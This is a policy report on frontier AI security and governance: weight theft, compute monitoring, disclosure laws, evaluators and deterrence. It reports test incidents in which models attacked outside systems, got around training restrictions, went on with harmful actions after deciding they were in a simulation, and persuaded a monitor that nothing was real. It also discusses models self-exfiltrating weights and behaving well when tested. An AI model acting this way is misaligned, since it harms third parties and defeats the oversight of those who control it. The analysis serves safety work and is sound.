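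Researchers tested this by rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5, one of the models, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, it acknowledged more possible harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model had looked more reassuring in July because it ended its attack once it identified the target as real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

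In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did better but were still willing about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real.

Other testers have seen similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, most by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so blocking that access would not have been the right safeguard in those tests.

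### From test accidents to catastrophe

These incidents are still far from a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts feared much worse behaviour than in the OpenAI case, partly because the company had reduced the model's safeguards for the test. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used for customers. Anthropic found no sign that its models had worked together, hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise.

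But companies deliberately reduce safeguards to measure the most a model can do, and they will do so again with stronger models. Even safeguards that reduce attempted attacks 100-fold may not be enough. If a model attempts an attack in one of every 100 unprotected runs, it would still do so in one of every 10,000 protected runs, or about 14 times in as many runs as Anthropic first reviewed.

The evidence of recklessness is weaker, since much of it is employees' opinions. Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew what releasing these models would mean feared that executives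 would put profits first. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a departing Anthropic researcher as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

The sources in the Axios report are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models they describe. The companies have also sometimes chosen caution over speed. By late August, OpenAI had paused some training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and it told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. But it did so only after its models had attacked another company. Its behaviour before July looks more like carelessness than a deliberate gamble, although an accident would do the same harm either way.

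### What thieves are known to have taken

The clearest proven case is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner cited. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the documents concerned AI chip technology. In September, a judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

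Ding took secrets that help a company build and run AI systems, not a finished model. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 never reached its weights. The distillation campaigns that US agencies blame on Chinese companies copy a model's answers rather than its weights. The closest precedents for the loss of a leading model's weights are the one or two leaks that RAND had counted by 2024.

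Silence about theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since victims may not notice a theft or may keep it quiet. Let p be the chance, before considering the silence, that someone has stolen a leading model, and d the chance that the public would know about such a theft by now. After hearing nothing, the chance of a theft is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 30% and d, the share of thefts the public would hear about, is 20%, the lack of public reports lowers the estimate only to about 26%. If d is 80%, the estimate falls to 8%. The value of d is unknown, but Anthropic's incidents suggest it could be low. The organisations Anthropic contacted had missed break-ins that used basic techniques, and a state's best hackers would take more care to hide.

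Anthropic could find its models' attacks because it had stored what the models did and wrote at each step, but a thief leaves no such record. Counting public cases therefore makes internal accidents look more common relative to theft than they really are. Companies that have not searched their records as thoroughly may also have undiscovered accidents of their own.

A model usually becomes a danger inside the company developing it before a stolen copy of it does. OpenAI's agents started getting around restrictions during training, before there was a finished model to steal, while a thief has to copy the weights, find chips and get the model running. But theft is harder to undo. OpenAI (2026) said in an update of 28 July that it had deactivated the model mainly responsible for the attack, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which nobody can do to a stolen copy.

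### Barriers that work against both

A model that tried to copy itself out would face many of the same obstacles as a thief. It would have to reach the weights, get a very large file through the company's network and find enough chips to run the copy. Access controls, limits on outgoing data and cloud providers' customer checks can therefore hinder both. After the July attack, OpenAI tightened access to weights and cut more of its research systems off from the internet, although the agents involved had been looking for test answers rather than their own weights.

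Theft can also lead to loss of control. A criminal group that stole a model like OpenAI's would probably supervise it less well than OpenAI did, and could accidentally release it onto outside systems.

Protecting the weight file does not stop a model from doing harm from the computers it already runs on. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Even at 10 kilobytes of traffic each, they would all have passed through the 10-megabit connection in the earlier example in a little over two minutes, compared with eighteen and a half days for the weights. To stop such an attack, a company has to block the model's access to outside systems completely or monitor what it does there.

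Complete isolation, as planned for SL5, could stop both a remote thief and a runaway model, but the developer has to check that it works. OpenAI's agents found flaws in their barrier, and Anthropic's models used a connection the company thought was closed. A developer that wants protection against both dangers soon could begin with these checks, because they need no new chips or buildings.

No barrier of this kind protects against a developer that knowingly takes too much risk, because the developer decides when to open it.

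### Models the public cannot use

Companies' internal use of AI is among the least regulated uses, although it often involves the most capable models. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) attributes this to rules that mostly apply once a company puts a product on the market. The European Union's AI Act imposes some duties during development but largely leaves out tools that a company never intends to sell.

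In its first announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI said a "pre-release" model had been involved. A week later, it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A law that required a risk report only at release would never have required one for this model.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not plan to release. One of them, which it calls Model 2, does a lot of the company's coding and generates data. If Anthropic trains later models on that data, mistakes or hidden aims in the unreleased model could affect products that customers use.

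The gap will grow if companies decide that their best models are too dangerous to release. Mills reported that both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and that they could still offer products based on them for science, mathematics and business. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether a company has released a model if customers can buy its results but cannot query it directly. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping a model private prevents customers from misusing it, but it means fewer outsiders can find its faults.

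Governments can avoid the problem by attaching duties to events before release. If developers had to give notice at the start of a large training run, governments would know that the model exists, whatever the company plans to do with it. Security requirements could begin when partly trained weights become worth stealing, and a risk report could be due before employees start using the model widely. OpenAI's new internal rules already apply whether or not a model is released. The company now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

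Mehta proposes a score to help a government decide which internal models need the strongest controls:

risk score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. Reach is the share of other systems and users that the model could affect, compared with the most widely deployed model. A model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero however capable it was, so Mehta adds a minimum value for reach. If that minimum were 0.05 and the model could reach half as much as the most widely deployed one, the score would be ten times too low. Mehta would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed. But when OpenAI's agents regained internet access on July 8, the alert that led the company to investigate came 11 days later.

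## What laws and agreements have required first

Most binding rules on frontier AI require disclosure. They usually let each company decide how well to protect its model weights. No AI safety law now in force in the United States or the European Union requires data-centre owners to report large clusters of AI chips. A 2023 US executive order covered all three subjects, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

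### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop the most capable models (Federal Register, 2023). These companies had to report what they were training or planning to train, who held the model weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

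The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Biden could therefore impose the duties without a vote in Congress, but a later president could also end them without one.

Until the Commerce Department set other limits, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by fast links and could together perform, in theory, 10^20 operations a second.

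That was a high limit for clusters. A cluster of that size, running at its full theoretical speed, would finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example could finish the same run in 100 days. But if each had a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, their combined peak would be less than a third of the limit. The developer would have had to report the training run, but because nobody would have had to report the cluster, the cluster reports could not have revealed a developer who trained there without reporting the run.

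The order also set no minimum security standard, so a company with weak protection could comply by describing it accurately. Belfield saw such reports as a first stage. Governments could later follow the security reports with required security levels like RAND's, and the cluster reports with usage reports and inspections. They could also use independent tests to decide whether a company may release a model.

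Few of these later stages have happened. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models. In September 2024, it proposed requiring regular reports from developers and cluster owners. It had finished neither rule when Donald Trump returned to office. He rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. All the reporting duties ended together, so their removal doesn't show which of them worked best.

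### An export licence for weights

In its last full week, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first US export rule to control model weights. Companies would need a licence to send a closed model's weights to most countries if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies would face fewer restrictions. The rule also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy.

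Open models catch up so quickly that the control on any released model would probably have lapsed within a year, by which time a thief would have had little left to gain from stealing the model.

But the rule dealt with deliberate transfers, so it did not directly address theft. It could improve security at foreign sites by attaching conditions to exports, but a company that kept its weights in a badly protected data centre in the United States would not have broken the rule.

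Two days before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections were mainly to the limits on chips, but the administration dropped the control on weights too.

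### California's two bills

California tried to regulate all three subjects in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have required developers to protect their models against unauthorised access, be able to shut them down and hire an outside auditor every year. Operators of computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

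He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it came into force in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law also protects whistleblowers. It places no duties on cluster operators and does not require audits.

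On security, SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights against copying or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because one that commits to "appropriate" protection is much harder to penalize than one that commits to SL3.

SB 53 is weaker still on reporting theft. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its frontier model would not have to tell the state until the copy had hurt someone, and by then it might be impossible to trace the harm to the copy.

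New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to the other two laws but requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, one of the main duties that California had dropped.

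The fines are small for these companies. Anthropic has recently been spending $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost a company far more, but only if someone discovers the violation.

### A binding security duty in Europe

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American laws. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Under Commission guidance, developers should estimate the total before a large pretraining run, so they can send the notice before the model exists. None of the three state laws requires such a notice for each run, although they apply to developers that have begun training. The Commission still depends on the developer's own estimate,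 because no cloud provider has to confirm it.

Developers must also test these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, though the Act doesn't define "adequate".

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that covers insiders and non-state attackers, which is close to RAND's SL3 and well short of SL5. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. Signatories have five days to report a serious security breach, including the copying of weights, even if nobody has been hurt. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way.

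The table compares these rules with the 2023 order and the two main federal steps of 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Disclosure | Security duty | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–25) | 10^26 operations; separate limit for clusters | Training plans, test results and clusters, to the government | Report how the company protects weights | None required | None in the order itself |
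| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice of the model; serious incidents | "Adequate" protection | The Commission can evaluate models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published framework and model reports; incidents within 15 days | Describe a plan and follow it | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
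| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | Published framework; incidents within 72 hours | Describe a plan and follow it | State office, but no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Classified test of hacking ability | Early access for the government, voluntary | None for the company's own weights | Government assessment | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | "Frontier models", undefined | Reports to the company's board | None against theft | Outside auditor or evaluator | None |

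The European fine is the only one in the table that rises with the company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission could not impose such fines until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. California enacted a weaker law a year after the veto, and Biden's order gave the Commerce Department three months to act.

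### Early access instead of reporting

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 replaced the compute threshold with a test of what a model can do. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies would develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and Trump postponed the signing over complaints that the order went too far.

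Such a test can catch a dangerous model trained with little compute, but it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The government also can't run the test until there is a model to test, so it would learn about a training run later than under the 2023 order.

The order's statement of policy mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Its only related provision for frontier models makes the government's own access subject to requirements on cybersecurity and disloyal staff. The order doesn't require developers to protect their weights or anyone to report chips or clusters. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

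Events soon went beyond this voluntary scheme. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House then said it would keep the framework secret. In September, a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

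The shutdown is evidence of what a government can enforce quickly. The United States could use existing powers to stop a model from reaching customers, without a new law on any of the three measures. But without published criteria, other developers can't tell which abilities or weaknesses would lead to the same treatment, so they can't easily prepare for it. Outsiders also can't judge whether the government was right.

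### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Independent board members receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

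The accord covers neither weight theft nor compute monitoring. The passage quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) does mention cybersecurity, but as one of the dangers to watch for in the models, alongside biological and chemical threats. The companies also promise to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, a clear reference to the summer's incidents.

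The accord is weak even on transparency, because the reports go to the company's own board. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. The accord also mentions no consequence for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

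David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei, who signed the commitment for Anthropic and later outlined a much stricter law, called it only "a start". Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute considered it a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

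Academics were also divided over the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor who thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust and expected incidents like the summer's hacks to have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

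The accord would do some good if companies kept to it. The internal team in the second layer could catch mistakes like OpenAI's failure to switch on its monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which could make it easier for each of them to be cautious. But the critics are right that a company under pressure can skip a check without legal risk. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these steps, so the accord may change less than its signatories suggest.

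### Chips, clouds and foreign rivals

Compute monitoring has made more progress in trade policy than in AI safety law. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which covers foreign customers' use of chips through the cloud. Neither that bill nor the Chip Security Act, which covers the location of exported chips, had become law by mid-November.

Both bills are mainly about keeping computing power away from China. Neither would show the US government which American company is training its next model, or require an American data-centre owner to report a cluster used in the US. Tracking chips that might reach a rival is politically easier than tracking chips that belong to large domestic companies. A system for tracking exports could still provide some of the tools and staff for wider monitoring later.

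International agreements are divided in a similar way. According to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), nine governments agreed in November to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. Six days before that report, nine other governments and nine companies signed a safety declaration in Paris. The signatories included Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the United States, Google, Meta or xAI.

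In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use, which release-based rules don't cover. Signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious cyber incidents, which could include a theft of weights. But the declaration doesn't mention theft or compute monitoring, and it is a statement of intent with no penalties.

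### Merit or political ease

Lawmakers have some good reasons to begin with disclosure. Companies already write safety frameworks, and a regulator can see at once whether a company has published one. Checking whether a state could steal a model takes skilled inspectors and access to secret systems. Compute monitoring is easier to begin than such checks, since the 2023 order required only a report of each large cluster's location and size.

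The division of power between the states and the federal government also affected which requirements came first. California and New York can demand documents from companies that do business there, but the federal government controls export licences, security clearances and intelligence about foreign hackers. With Congress largely inactive, states wrote most of the binding American rules, and they relied on powers they had, such as demanding documents.

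The changes between drafts, however, suggest that disclosure comes first because it is politically easier. SB 53 dropped the audits and cluster rules in SB 1047, New York's maximum fines fell by 90%, and the federal period of early access shrank from 90 days to 30. Objections about burden explain much of this, and none of the changes followed evidence that the stronger version would prevent less harm. The usual practice of requiring disclosure first is therefore good evidence that it is the easiest measure to adopt, but very weak evidence that it is the most valuable.

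Europe is an exception because its law requires security. But the law leaves a voluntary code to define how much security is enough, and the code contains little on protection against hostile states.

The public would probably accept stricter rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good. Respondents didn't have to choose between specific measures, though, and few voters are likely to have a view on cluster reports. The companies care much more about such details. The same article also reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This helps explain why broad public worry may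 not produce strict rules, though it doesn't prove that donations shaped the accord.

Even disclosure laws could be undone. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the White House also needs Congress to act. In March it requested a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state rules, including those that "regulate AI development", according to HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2026). An earlier attempt to block state AI rules for ten years passed the House but failed in the Senate, partly because nobody knew what federal standard would replace them.

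Some of the missing duties would be easy to add. California could require developers to report any theft of frontier weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt, by deleting a few words from its definition of an incident. Congress could restore the 2023 requirement to report large computing clusters, with a lower threshold. A threshold of 10^19 operations a second, a tenth of the old one, would cover the 29,000-chip cluster in the example, and the owner would need to report little more than the cluster's address and computing power.

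## How the measures support and obstruct one another

Each of the three measures makes the other two easier in some ways and harder in others. For example, a government may be unable to monitor how people use a finished model unless the weights stay in a few secure places. But letting outsiders check a company's safety adds to the people a spy could recruit.

### Where one measure needs another

Brundage's claim that security must come before other rules is weak for training runs but much stronger for inference. According to Scher and Thiergart, checking how people use a model requires that the monitor know of every running copy and that each copy run with the agreed oversight. After a single leak of the weights, the monitor can no longer be sure of knowing about every copy. In the earlier example, a thief with 16 chips could run 64 copies that no monitor knew about.

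The solution Scher and Thiergart consider most promising is to keep the weights in the data centre where the company trained the model, or in a few others, and watch those sites closely. They estimate this would take one to five years. For an international agreement, the security would also have to hold against the country that hosts the data centre, since that country might want to run secret copies. Security that stops only foreign spies could therefore fail to reassure other governments.

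A more speculative design would run one layer of the model only in a monitored data centre. Every answer would have to pass through that layer, so the monitor could count all use of the model, wherever the rest of the computation took place. This would work only if nobody could reproduce the layer.

Some equipment can serve both security and monitoring. The limit on outgoing data in the earlier example would slow down a thief. It would also make it hard for a site to join a training run spread over several places, because the site could send only about five uncompressed updates in 100 days. The limit would not affect training within the site.

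Chip records help a government decide what to protect. A register of large clusters shows where companies could train or run a frontier model, and developers' reports can show which of those sites hold the weights. Security agencies could then send their few experts to the places where a theft would do the most harm.

Disclosure lets the government check whether protection works. Anthropic disputed its reported security grade because the assessors had no access to its internal systems. An evaluator with an employee's access could settle part of that dispute by trying to copy a harmless file as large as the model weights out of the company's network.

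Slower progress at the leading companies would also help security, because engineers would have more time to protect each new model and rivals would gain less by stealing it. In Mozilla's comparison, closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. If closed models improved at half the speed and open ones stayed the same number of months behind, the ratio would fall to about 1.3.

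Security in turn makes it easier to slow down. Amodei wants American companies to spend more time on safety without giving up the country's lead, which IFP estimated at about eight months. A company could spend four of those months on safety and still be ahead, but not if a rival had stolen its best model. Scher and Thiergart add that if export controls and very strong weight security preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier development through domestic law for a while, without inspections abroad.

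### Evaluators as a security risk

Giving evaluators access adds more risk when fewer people already have it. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance each year of passing secrets to a spy. In a company where 500 people have access, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 39.4%, and adding six evaluators raises it to 39.7%. In a secure enclave with ten people, the same six evaluators raise the chance from 1.0% to 1.6%. The numbers are invented, but the conflict between scrutiny and security will probably grow as companies restrict access.

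Inspection on the developer's premises reduces this risk. Evaluators can read records on the company's computers and query a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, so they don't need to take sensitive files away. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. The company also controls the computers that evaluators use to look for its mistakes, so it could withhold records from them. Few organisations can do this work, and an evaluator that advises several developers could unintentionally pass one developer's methods to another, because its staff remember what they read.

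Foreign inspectors raise a harder problem, because a government may not want them near its secure sites. A military base already has guards and vetted staff, so it is an attractive place for an SL5 data centre. Scher and Thiergart advise against building AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, since few countries would admit foreign inspectors there. A separate guarded site would cost more but would still allow for an inspection agreement. Governments need to consider this before they build, because a data centre is hard to move.

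### Publishing without giving away methods

Published training details can help rivals, but developers can also use that danger as an excuse to publish very little. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply his idea to AI in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They accept that hiding a design can slow an attacker, but warn that relying on this makes people feel safer than they are and loses them the help of outsiders who would have found the design's flaws.

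This lesson applies more to security systems than to training methods. A developer can explain how it limits outgoing data without helping a thief much, provided the limit works. But a rival who learns a training method benefits from it without breaking into anything.

Known weaknesses that have not yet been fixed are a special case. Researchers who find a software flaw often tell the software's owner privately and delay publishing the details so that the owner can fix it first. Anthropic could do the same with the security caveats in its August risk report, publishing each one after fixing the weakness it describes.

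Disclosure in tiers extends this approach to other information. A simple version might look like this:

| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | Safety plans, serious incidents, evaluators' conclusions, older technical details |
| A regulator, in confidence | Planned training runs, total compute, recent security breaches |
| Evaluators on the premises | Unreleased models, internal records, the division of compute between projects |
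| Nobody outside the company | A copy of the weights |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR already works somewhat like this. METR may publish its conclusions and the company cannot veto them, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's October assessment had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

Apollo Research proposes a format that would make such conclusions easier to judge. A developer would make specific safety claims, such as that no single employee can copy the weights, and evaluators would try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. Readers would know exactly what the evaluators had tested, even if they couldn't see the evidence. A developer could still avoid tests of its weak points by choosing easy claims, so a regulator would need to set a minimum list of claims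 to test.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Confidential computing could let a government test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. A government testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon would want to keep its questions secret because they may contain dangerous details.

Both sides would first inspect and approve a testing program. The chip would confirm that it was running exactly that program, decrypt the weights and questions only inside its protected hardware, and release only an agreed result, such as a score. Inspectors could compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with one from the model customers use, to make sure the developer hadn't submitted a weaker or better-behaved model.

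Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of the hardware to be available soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state. Even perfect hardware would not improve a poor test. A model that behaves unusually well when it detects a test will do the same on a sealed chip. Fixed tests also can't replace an evaluator who notices something odd in a company's records and asks an employee about it.

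The same technology could help countries check each other. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the basic difficulty the "transparency-security tradeoff", because a country must reveal information to prove that it is keeping an agreement and may believe that this makes it less secure. One of their solutions combines special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that all sides have checked, where inspectors could examine sensitive work without exposing it. They judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

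Scher and Thiergart also suggest that two countries could jointly build an AI evaluator to examine each side's models and report only the agreed conclusions. It could investigate much more deeply than a fixed test can. They think AI systems could do this work in one to four years. But both countries would have to trust the evaluator, and they would want it most if they already had reason to distrust advanced AI.

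### When secrecy hides the danger

Strict secrecy can keep a company's own staff from recognising a problem. An evaluator may need to compare a model's training, test results and monitoring. If the company keeps information about each in a separate, highly secret compartment, RAND's strictest rules for research methods would give the evaluator access to only one.

Secrecy also gives more power to the few people who know what a model can do. If only some executives and officials know, nobody else can object when they take too much risk or use the model for their own ends.

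Governments could vet a small group of auditors and give them access across compartments. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how the US government already has to keep models confidential when developers submit them for testing. But clearances take time and exclude many foreign experts. Cleared auditors also can't tell the public everything they learn, and a government could withdraw the clearance of an auditor who criticised its projects.

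The White House's testing framework is secret. A columnist for Semafor pointed out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars. The columnist suspected that the methods hardly existed yet, but outsiders can't check that. For verification in general, Harack and colleagues recommend keeping the content of tests secret but making the system that runs them public. If the White House did this, experts could look for weaknesses in the process without helping developers prepare for particular questions.

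### Competition for people, time and goodwill

Funding for evaluation is growing quickly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, $2 billion would pay for 800 evaluators over that period, compared with the six METR has at Anthropic.

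Finding 800 suitable people would be much harder than paying them. Those who can evaluate frontier models could also design safeguards or test a company's defences, so staffing one measure leaves fewer people for the others. Clearance requirements reduce the supply further.

How to fund evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic wants them to be independent of the company they assess, but companies now provide much of their funding. A government could instead charge every large developer a fee and let an independent body choose the evaluators. That would require a law, and the measures also compete for legislators' time.

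Legislators can put the measures in one bill or pass them separately. Suppose each of three separate bills has an independent 50% chance of passing, and a combined bill has a 30% chance. Separate bills would produce 1.5 measures on average, compared with 0.9 for the combined bill, but the chance of getting all three would be only 12.5%, compared with 30%. Separate bills are therefore better unless the measures achieve little without each other. Most of the first steps are useful alone, though inference monitoring is a clear exception. For example, a government can count chips without having secured any weights, and it can protect whistleblowers without doing either.

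Companies' goodwill matters most while outsiders depend on it for access. If a voluntary evaluation leads directly to a large fine, other companies will probably let evaluators see less. A legal right of access would largely solve this, but it would take longer to arrange. Governments could therefore accept voluntary access now while they draft the law, and tell companies in advance which findings will have consequences.

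### Does deterrence limit how much security is desirable?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments keep advanced AI from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking high-end chips, stopping smuggling and protecting the weights of the most advanced models. But it relies on deterrence between rival states.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to use superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) to dominate the others would have to expect them to sabotage its project. They might begin with cyberattacks and eventually bomb its data centres. The clearest trigger would be a large group of AI systems developing their own successors without human researchers.

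Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that rival projects should stay visible and vulnerable to each other. They advise states not to protect their projects against sabotage in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' work or steal their best models. On this view, a government could make war more likely by securing its weights too well.

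This kind of deterrence requires states to observe one another's AI projects closely. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons why they may not be able to. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, as DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 model showed. A breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it, and many separate laboratories are hard to watch. Finally, a spy who can observe a project may also be able to steal from it.

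An example shows how dangerous poor visibility could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. If it is, intelligence agencies raise the alarm 90% of the time, and if it isn't, they raise a false alarm 10% of the time. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

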